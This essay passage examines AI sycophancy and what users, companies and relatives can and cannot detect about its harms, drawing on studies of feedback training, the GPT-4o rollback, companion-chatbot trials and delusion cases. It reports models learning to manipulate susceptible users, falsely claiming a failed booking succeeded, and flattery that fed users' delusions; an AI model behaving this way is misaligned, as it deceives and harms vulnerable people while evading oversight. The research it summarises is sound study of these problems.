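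Emails improved in every group, by an average of 0.24 to 0.34 points, and their final quality didn't differ significantly between groups. People who got the franker feedback added about 15 words, compared with 9 for those who got the default. So on this task, a user who preferred the agreeable assistant lost nothing that the researchers could measure. The researchers suggest that the emails may have been too easy for some participants. Unlike Ruth's formula, a polite complaint about headphones also gives an assistant few chances to endorse a serious mistake.

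### Training on approval

A misleading rating matters more once a company trains a model on it. Warnings about this predate the current models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of their tests. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the first model to produce more replies like those rated well and fewer like those rated badly, then repeated this with new conversations. In chats resembling therapy, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them. The model began giving such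 replies within a few rounds of training.

Real users differ, and many would rate a therapist more highly for telling them a hard truth. The researchers therefore ran versions of the experiment in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. They gave these users backgrounds that made them seem dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans. It kept giving everyone else sensible advice, because those users rated sensible advice highly.

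An average rating would hide this. Suppose that 80% of users approve of an assistant, and that retraining raises approval to 100% among the susceptible 2% and leaves it unchanged among the rest:

0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 100% = 80.4%

The company would see a slight improvement, all of which would come from the people it was harming.

Standard safety tests didn't reveal the problem either. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, probably because the benchmarks' questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

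In another of the experiments, the assistant tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Even users who aren't gullible might approve of that reply, because they rate it before they find out that they have no ticket.

The researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful encouragement in the therapy chats, but it improved the benchmark scores.

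Williams and colleagues ran these experiments on simulated users. They decided which users were susceptible and made those users reward harmful replies, so the results can't show how many real people are like them. The results do show that if a small group rewards harmful replies, training on ratings can produce an assistant that harms that group and treats everyone else well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

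A few months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In training, the company scored the model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

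Before launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI weighed the unease of a few testers against the positive response from users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

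OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Ratings thus contributed to the failure twice. They pushed the model towards flattery in training, and OpenAI then released it because trial users approved of it. The testers had noticed something that this approval didn't reflect. Their job was to judge the model's behaviour, whereas the users were mostly trying to get something done.

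The episode also offers some evidence in favour of user feedback. OpenAI monitored feedback after the release, along with other signals, and thanked the people who had spoken up. The flattery was so conspicuous that users noticed and objected within days. A milder version might have earned the same good ratings in the trial without provoking objections.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it would do less for someone like Ruth, who has been satisfied since March.

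### What has changed since

OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and it committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when trials with users look good. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now use much more than human feedback to train models, often including artificial examples generated from a written description of how the model should behave. Human feedback still plays a central part in training.

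Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next but has not disappeared. Naveed and Fain's 2026 test of the default version of GPT-5.4-mini shows how much can remain. Meanwhile, the share of rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the rise was due to the models, the users or the kinds of conversation that people choose to rate.

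A preference model's scores may matter more than any single rating, because they guide training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such a reply, generated 32 answers to each, and had another model judge which answers were disempowering.

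They then selected the answer that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets, which imitates the effect of training harder on its scores. Suppose half of the answers to a message are disempowering. If the scores are unrelated to disempowerment, the top-scoring answer will be disempowering half the time, whatever the size of the set. If the model always scores disempowering answers below the others, the top answer from a set of five will be disempowering only when all five are, which happens about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

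The real preference model behaved much more like the indifferent one. Choosing answers by its scores didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but training on the scores wouldn't reliably remove such answers.

Some of the answers that the researchers labelled disempowering look harmless. In one conversation, an overwhelmed user who had a report due at five and hadn't eaten by one o'clock asked the assistant to "just decide for me". Both answers told the user to eat first. The one labelled disempowering gave a short list of orders, while the other added that the user knew their situation best and asked what sounded more doable. The preference model scored the orders much higher (0.84 against −0.14), and many people in that situation would also prefer them. The researchers also found that the judging model sometimes gave different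 verdicts on answers with no apparent difference. The test is therefore better evidence about bossy advice than about validation that feeds a delusion.

### Return visits

Companies also treat people coming back as a good sign. Sharma and colleagues used about fourteen months of rated conversations to compare a topic's popularity with the share of its conversations that had moderate or severe potential for distortion. In months when mental health and psychology made up more of the conversations, that share tended to be higher for the topic (a correlation of 0.92). For software development, the correlation was −0.92.

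The correlation doesn't establish that people return to the topics in which Claude defers to them most. Fourteen monthly figures that rise or fall together over a year will be strongly correlated whatever the cause. The researchers also point out that the pattern could appear even if users disliked disempowering replies on every topic. If such replies became more common everywhere and drove people away, but less so from conversations about mental health, those conversations would make up a growing share of the total even as the replies in them got worse.

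People also return for reasons other than approval. One group of conversations in the study involved users who repeatedly asked for reassurance, often after promising to stop, and some said they couldn't help it. These users would rank among Claude's most loyal if loyalty were measured by return visits.

### Counting complaints

Few complaints might seem to be better evidence of safety than many good ratings, because a complaint takes effort and usually concerns something specific. But a harmed user complains only after recognising the harm, and then only if they decide to report it:

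complaints = people harmed × share who recognise the harm × share of those who report it

The figures in this table are invented, and one in ten of the people who recognise the harm reports it in every row.

| | People harmed | Share who recognise it | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious harm | 1,000 | 60% | 60 |
| A harm that is hard to notice | 1,000 | 5% | 5 |
| Twice the harm, half the recognition | 2,000 | 2.5% | 5 |
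| Half the harm, four times the recognition | 500 | 20% | 10 |

The first two products harm the same number of people, but the first gets twelve times as many complaints. If the second product becomes more persuasive, so that it harms twice as many people but the share who notice falls by half, the company still receives five complaints. Flattery could plausibly have both effects, because the trust that leads a user to accept a false belief also makes them less likely to suspect where it came from.

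In the last row, the company has improved the product and told users what to watch for. Half as many people are harmed but complaints double, so a manager who judged the change by complaints alone would reverse it.

Estimating harm from complaints is no easier, because the number of complaints doesn't show what share of the people harmed recognise the harm. If a company receives five complaints and knows that one in ten people who recognise the harm report it, then fifty people have recognised it. That could mean 83 people were harmed if 60% of them recognise it, or 5,000 if only 1% do.

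Complaints can also mislead a company about how serious the harm is. Suppose that 900 people suffer a mild harm, such as bad advice about a quarrel, and 20% of them recognise it. Another 100 develop a delusion, and 1% of them recognise it. If one in ten of those who recognise a harm report it, the company can expect 18 complaints about the advice and 0.1 about delusions. It would probably never hear from anyone with a delusion. The difference would be smaller if delusions often ended in a crisis that made the person recognise them.

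The share who report is also uncertain. Some people who recognise a harm blame themselves, and others just stop using the product. Reporting can also take persistence, as Allan Brooks found when he tried to tell OpenAI what had happened to him. The Ruth who knows and accepts the downside of her evenings wouldn't complain, since she doesn't think anything has gone wrong. Some complaints come from people who haven't been harmed, including many of the Reddit users who found ChatGPT's compliments irritating.

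Complaints are still worth reading. A single detailed complaint can reveal a problem nobody was looking for, and a sudden rise is a reason to investigate. The company can conclude much less from a low number of complaints, unless it also knows how many harmed users notice the harm. To find that out, someone has to identify harmed users without waiting for them to complain, then ask them what they think has happened.

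## Do users come to see the harm with time?

OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction assumes that users who overrate an assistant in the first week will judge it more accurately after a few months. This happens to some extent, since people do tire of a very friendly chatbot. But they can become more attached to it even as they enjoy it less, and both changes can happen without them noticing that it is harming them.

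### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience, which is the pleasure someone gets from it, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes may still crave them. Ratings mostly measure liking, while return visits come closer to measuring wanting.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot that seeks a relationship with its users would pull the two apart. They used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Theirs made Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and act as if it cared about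 the user. A multiplier, λ, set the dose:

steered activity = ordinary activity + λ × vector

A positive λ made the chatbot warmer and a negative one made it colder and more formal. The team compared five versions, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Steering allows finer control than written instructions, and users can't easily undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. Raising λ also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so the warmer versions in the experiment probably flattered people more.

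The trials included 3,534 adults in the UK. Of these, 2,028 signed up to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed their personal lives or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

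The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. All ratings are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful it was, whole month | No significant difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher |
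| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional and social health after the month | No significant difference |

People's preference for the warm versions mostly faded because they slowly tired of them and grew fonder of the cold ones. A company that chose between them on first impressions would overestimate how much its users would prefer the warm chatbot a month later. It would still have made the same choice if it had waited, since people still preferred the warm versions at the twentieth session.

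"Separation distress", meaning sadness at the end of the week's conversations, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was also faster with warmer versions. In a good friendship, excitement fades too, but people usually come to feel better understood.

The study measured this distress with a single question, and the rise came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of the rise may have been ordinary sadness at finishing a pleasant, paid routine, but that wouldn't explain why the warm versions produced more sadness than the cold ones, because the study ended for everyone.

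The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to these two trials.

The team then traced how each participant's liking and wanting changed over the month. They found that 23.0% came to want the chatbot more and like it less, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency. But wanting rose in 68% of all participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated (0.68 × 0.41). The study found fewer than that, which makes the 23.0% figure less alarming than it sounds.

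The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who also discussed their personal lives instead of policy.

None of this shows that the chatbot harmed them. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect within a month is unlikely in either direction. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional health.

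People who discussed their personal lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A rougher comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy group had improved while the personal group had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues read this as a possible opportunity cost. A missed improvement is especially hard for users to notice, because they feel no worse than before. At the end, 93.2% of participants said they had enjoyed the study.

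### Does being remembered make the difference?

In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much people liked it or on their health. Memory may therefore not explain Ruth's attachment to her assistant, even though it remembers her dog's name. Participants did notice when the chatbot had memory, rating how much it seemed to remember earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 33 when it had none. Memory also shifted their view of the chatbot slightly from tool toward friend, by 3 points out of 100.

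A shorter experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a language model on five consecutive days. Some used a model with access to their earlier sessions, some used one given a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in, and the rest used one with no information about them. Changes in how competent, useful and close the model seemed came mostly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

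Users may also mistake warmth for memory. In the Kirk trial, even among participants whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with warm versions found it more personalised. But four weeks of short conversations give a chatbot much less to remember than months of evening conversations, so these studies can't rule out an effect of memory on someone like Ruth.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues studied flattery more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations about personal matters over three weeks, and didn't know which version they had. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effects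 may be larger than in an ordinary mix of conversations.

People with the flattering assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a scale of 1 to 7), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. So flattery seems to have made that time less satisfying without reducing it.

The researchers think that flattery raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People who used the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, but this gap was only 0.13 points among those who used the flattering assistant. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction between the two groups. This part of the evidence is weaker because the experiment randomised which assistant people used, not how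 well understood they felt.

An assistant that takes the user's side in every quarrel might also make the other people look worse. The team tested this with another 1,099 people and found that a single flattering conversation did not lead them to blame the other person more. Repeated conversations could still have that effect.

In a separate experiment with 592 people, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand a personal problem after discussing it with the flattering assistant. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. These effects were also small, but they suggest how an assistant could make talking to a friend seem less worthwhile.

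People did not turn against the flattering assistant over time. They consistently found its conversations more helpful than people with the neutral assistant did, and felt better after them. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the assistant forgot each conversation before the next. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, by contrast, people felt less understood over time. The two studies used different models and questions, and half of Kirk's participants were discussing policy, so it isn't clear whether people generally come to feel more or less understood by an AI.

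By the end, people who used the flattering assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They felt supported by it, but without the benefits that support from other people often brings: they felt no better understood by the people in their lives than the neutral group did, and showed no more intellectual humility.

In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, without labels, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering version was the most popular, and 54.6% chose it, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

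Each of these conversations lasted only three exchanges, so the choice reflects the kind of first impression that faded in Kirk's trial. The 500 people had not taken part in the three-week study. Nobody knows what that study's participants would have chosen at the end, or whether learning about the effect on their social lives would have changed their minds.

### An effect that no participant could identify

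The 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the flattered group would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. A participant who rated her week at 5 could not know whether she would have rated it 5 or 6 with a different assistant.

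Comparing group averages can reveal a difference that one user can't see in her own life, because people's good and bad weeks largely cancel out. The difference of 0.19 points was a fifth of a standard deviation, so individual scores typically varied by about 0.95 points. With about 340 people in each group, chance would typically separate the two averages by only about 0.07 points (0.95 × √(2/340)), less than half the observed difference.

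The data still came entirely from users' own reports, but participants only had to say how satisfying their social lives were. They didn't need to notice a change or work out its cause, because the researchers could identify both by comparing randomly assigned groups. Ruth could accurately say how satisfying her social life was, even if she would be wrong about why her answer had changed.

Asking users directly how a chatbot has affected their social lives can give a different result from measuring their social health separately. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their social interactions and relationships. The correlation was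 0.61 after a week and 0.71 at the end. But there was no significant link between seeing Replika as humanlike and having better social health on a separate questionnaire, which included items about belonging to a community and enjoying things done with others.

The people most enthusiastic about Replika's effect on their relationships did not report noticeably better social lives. They may have been crediting Replika with a benefit it hadn't provided, or the benefit may have been real but too small for the questionnaire to detect, since only 78 people completed the Replika half of the study.

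Taking the chatbot away lets users compare their lives with and without it. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, participants went two weeks without AI assistants and then described how their social interactions had changed. About 41.5% of the responses described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a change for the worse or a mixture.

Those impressions are less reliable than the difference between the randomised groups, because the participants knew they had given up AI and some may have expected to feel better for it. The group comparison could also be misleading, because 14% of the people with the long break and 26% of those with the short one dropped out before the final survey, and those who left the two groups may have differed in how lonely they were. However, the researchers adjusted for missing answers and got similar results.

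The break reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but how much time they spent on it each day made no difference. Two weeks after the study, people from the long-break group said they were using AI less than the others. But the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups.

The importance of the flattery result is open to dispute. The team planned to measure social satisfaction but labelled the measure exploratory, so the result needs replication. The study lasted three weeks, and the effect could grow, level off or disappear after that. The neutral group also used an AI, and the group without one answered only the first and last surveys, so the weekly ratings don't show whether the flattering AI left people worse off than having no AI.

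Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects add up when hundreds of millions of people use these systems, which is reasonable but equally true of small benefits. They also found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties or unusual trust in AI. If the effects are not concentrated in these groups, the typical harm may be slight, and a user who tolerates it for good company may not be making a mistake.

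### Trials that find benefits or no harm

Several experiments support users' claims that their companions help them. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured loneliness before and after people talked to a companion chatbot. A single session reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Daily use over a week also reduced it consistently. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, adds that the loneliest people benefited most and that the effect was temporary without longer use.

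Participants got more relief than they had expected. People can therefore underestimate how much a chatbot helps them as well as overlook its harms, and a sceptic who refuses to try one may be as badly informed as an enthusiast.

A longer study also found a benefit from companions, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. People who followed a programme of conversations with Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than a comparison group with access to counselling and mental health activities. But the programme involved regularly sharing feelings and completing psychological assessments, so it was more structured than ordinary use.

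The relief can depend on when researchers measure it. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after journaling, but only those who had texted another student were less lonely at the end. Loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and about 2% in each of the others, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

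This is compatible with De Freitas and colleagues' results. A conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening and leave someone just as lonely two weeks later. A user who rates the conversation when it ends would be right about the short-term relief. The UBC researchers stress that their study does not show chatbots are harmful. The students had plenty of potential friends around them, and senior author Elizabeth Dunn thinks a companion might do more for isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

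In the study comparing Replika with word games, three weeks of using Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, notes that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika when the researchers checked four weeks later. This makes it harder to claim that companions are inherently addictive, at least for people who start using one because a study pays them to.

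In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial with 981 people. They compared text with two types of voice, and personal conversations with other kinds, and detected no significant effects of these differences on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without one.

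Year-long studies are less reassuring, but they aren't randomised. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found evidence only for the reverse, that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

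A study of Character.ai users, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with others. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second about a year later. The researchers adjusted for this, but adjustment cannot recover the missing answers. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots altogether. Some may have stopped because they recognised a harm, but people also stop because they are bored or have made new friends.

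*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, describes dependency and the displacement of human contact as documented in some groups of users, but their effect on the wider population as still unmeasured. For now, a contented user who hears that companions make people lonelier can fairly reply that most of the randomised trials don't show it.

### How some people found out

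Averages reveal little about people whose beliefs have become badly detached from reality, and some of these people eventually realise what has happened. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, stopped believing in it. ChatGPT had told him his work could break encryption, so he warned government authorities in Canada and the United States. Nobody answered, and he began to have doubts. He then took the claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it said none of it was real.

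Brooks had been sceptical at first and had told ChatGPT that he hadn't finished high school. It replied that this gave him a unique perspective, which turned his objection into another reason to believe. The authorities' silence was harder to explain away because ChatGPT had no control over it.

James, a man in upstate New York who goes by his middle name, believed that ChatGPT was alive and that he had to rescue it from OpenAI. He spent $900 on a computer to house it and kept the plan secret from the company. Then, a few paragraphs into a New York Times article about Brooks, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me."

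Unlike his own conversations, the article showed James how such a story had ended for a stranger in Toronto, and he could read about that man's chatbot without having to defend his own. The resemblance was also evidence against his belief that he had found the one chatbot that had come to life, because two such stories would then be a strange coincidence, but they are to be expected if ChatGPT tends to go along with such ideas.

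Other beliefs become harder to hold when an expected event doesn't happen. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, about ChatGPT users and their delusions, Micky Small recalls going to a beach in April 2025 for a sunset date with a fellow writer called Aven, who never came. Such an absence is hard to miss, although someone who badly wants to believe can always find an excuse for it. Users also discover less dramatic mistakes by acting on them. In the Claude transcripts, users who expressed regret had often done so after sending messages Claude had drafted.

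Realising the truth can be painful. Brooks called it the most traumatic experience of his life and described shame, embarrassment and suicidal thoughts. He is now in therapy. A person who half suspects that months of work are worthless has a strong reason not to look further, which may delay the discovery even when the evidence is available.

James and Brooks now help to moderate a support group. James says that its members offer the disagreement he never got from ChatGPT, and that hearing from someone still in awe of their chatbot reminds him where he was heading. But people who join such groups or talk to reporters have already realised that something went wrong, or know someone else who is affected. Their accounts show how people can come to see the harm, but not how often this happens or how many people still believe what Brooks and James once believed.

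Ruth's formula could fail in the same way. She might send it to an astronomer and hear nothing back, or read about another clerk whose assistant had found music in the planets. Her loneliness is different because nobody promised her that giving up choir would make her happier, so there is no prediction to fail. The choir would get used to singing without her, and her evenings would still be pleasant.

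## What can family and friends see that the user cannot?

Ruth's sister has never read the conversations about the planets, but she knows that Ruth used to sing on Thursdays, go to bed before midnight and talk about other things. She can therefore notice that Ruth has changed without having an opinion on the formula.

A friend can sometimes also check the work that a chatbot has praised. In 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'*, a man named Michael asked on social media for a second opinion on a programming project, and his friend David offered to look at it. The code either didn't run properly or did nothing. Conversations with ChatGPT had convinced Michael that he had found a critical flaw in humanity's understanding of physics, and he then sent David thousands of pages of them. The two had discussed religion and theories about the world for years, but David now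 felt as if he were talking to a member of a cult.

David could test the code himself, and he remembered how Michael used to talk. He was also lucky that Michael had asked, because many users never show anyone their conversations.

### What users and relatives report

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 first-hand reports of harm from affected users with 90 second-hand reports from people who know an affected user. Of the second-hand reports, 40 came from parents, siblings or children, 27 from partners and 8 from friends.

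The Human Line Project collected the reports through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. It also runs the support group that Allan Brooks and James help moderate. Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* reports that Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old from Quebec, founded the project after a loved one's involvement with ChatGPT ended in a court-ordered hospital stay of several weeks.

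Two clinicians read each report and recorded which problems it mentioned, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Problem mentioned | First-hand reports (95) | Second-hand reports (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Harm encouraged by the chatbot | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Relatives mostly described changes they could see or hear in the user, such as withdrawing or insisting on something strange. Users more often described what the chatbot had written and how hard it was to stop using it.

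Relatives mentioned intensive use, meaning most of the waking day or repeated sessions of at least eight hours, about twice as often as users did (31.1% against 14.7%). But the clinicians counted use as compulsive only if the person had trouble controlling it, and a relative who sees only the long hours can't tell whether the user is trying to stop.

The two columns are hard to compare because they describe different people. Anyone who sent in a first-hand report had already connected the harm with a chatbot, so the first column leaves out users who hadn't made that connection. Their relatives could still report their cases, and this alone would make loss of insight more common in the second column.

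The questions differed too. The relatives' form asked directly whether the person had become isolated, then listed isolation again in a checklist of harms. It did not ask what the chatbot had written. These choices may have strongly influenced both the 84.4% and the 1.1% figures. The gap in compulsive use is harder to explain this way because the checklist included addictions, although a tick in that box may not have met the clinicians' definition of compulsive use.

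Morrin and colleagues also suggest that relatives may report more severe or conspicuous cases than users do. Hospital admissions give this little support, since they appear in 20.0% of first-hand and 22.2% of second-hand reports. But relationship breakdown was far more common in second-hand reports (47.8% against 18.9%), and four described suicides, which only other people can report.

Nobody verified the accounts, and people chose whether to send one. According to The Logic, the project's staff and volunteers searched Reddit for stories of harm and sent questionnaires to victims, friends and relatives. Brisson is one of the paper's authors. The clinicians agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions (Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The reports suggest what relatives tend to notice, but they can't show how often,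 because relatives who noticed nothing didn't write in.

### What other people judge better

Psychologists have compared the two points of view more carefully, though not in people who use chatbots. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) had 79 students spend four days wearing a small recorder that switched on at intervals. The students rated how much they did each of 20 everyday things compared with the average person, and their closest friends and relatives rated them too. The researchers checked both sets of ratings against the recordings.

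Overall, the two were equally accurate, with an average correlation of 0.26 between ratings and behaviour. They were accurate about different things.

| Behaviour | Students' own ratings | Friends' and relatives' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Spending time with other people | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |

Time with other people matters most for someone like Ruth. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, friends and relatives could tell which of two random students spent more time with others in about 62% of cases, compared with about 54% for the students' own ratings and 50% for a coin toss. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on this item fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is suggestive at best. But many of the raters were parents or friends from home who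 didn't see the student every day, which makes their accuracy more impressive.

*Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) tested the theory that people judge their own hard-to-observe traits, such as anxiety, better than others do. The theory also predicts that others are better judges of traits that are flattering to have or embarrassing to lack, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge themselves fairly. The study had 165 people rate themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them.

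In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire describes some of the tests. One measured anxiety by having participants give a stern experimenter a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, while coders looked for nervous movements. Participants judged their own anxiety and self-esteem better than their friends did, but friends were better judges of the participants' intelligence and creativity. Neither group was better at judging talkativeness or assertiveness. The friends' ratings were too generous, but the people they rated highest tended to score highest.

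Later work supports parts of this. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, used recordings of 87 people and found modest effects. In the studies summarised in *Believing in one's abilities*, other people often judged someone's verbal intelligence better than that person did, but people mostly knew more about their own interpersonal abilities than others did.

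If Ruth and her sister disagree about how often Ruth sees anyone, the sister may well be closer to the truth, but Ruth probably knows better whether she is lonely. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire similarly recommends trusting people about their own mental and emotional lives.

The sister may also be a better judge of how likely Ruth is to have made a great discovery, since she doesn't need it to be true. *Others Sometimes Know Us Better Than We Know Ourselves* attributes blind spots partly to missing information and partly to motives that distort how people see themselves. Both apply to Ruth, who can't watch herself cancelling plans and badly wants to be right.

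But none of these studies tested whether friends can identify the cause of a change. Ruth's sister, like Ruth herself, can't see how Ruth would be living without the assistant. An effect as small as the one in the three-week flattery trial would be no easier for her sister to detect than for Ruth.

### How relatives go wrong

Some people object to AI companions before they know anything about the particular relationship. A participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) deleted a post within two hours because strangers called them psychotic and told them to see a therapist. They also received death threats. A relative with the same prejudice would see the relationship itself as a symptom, however well the user was doing. Some participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) said that their AI relationships helped them be more sociable or support other people better.

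Disapproval also makes it harder for family and friends to find out what is happening. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes people hiding AI relationships from friends and family to avoid being labelled "delusional". One participant in *Large Language Lovers* told their adult children that they used AI for business. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a young man's friends had criticised his AI relationship, but he struggled to end it. He told artist friends who opposed AI that he didn't use it, and felt sneaky and ashamed.

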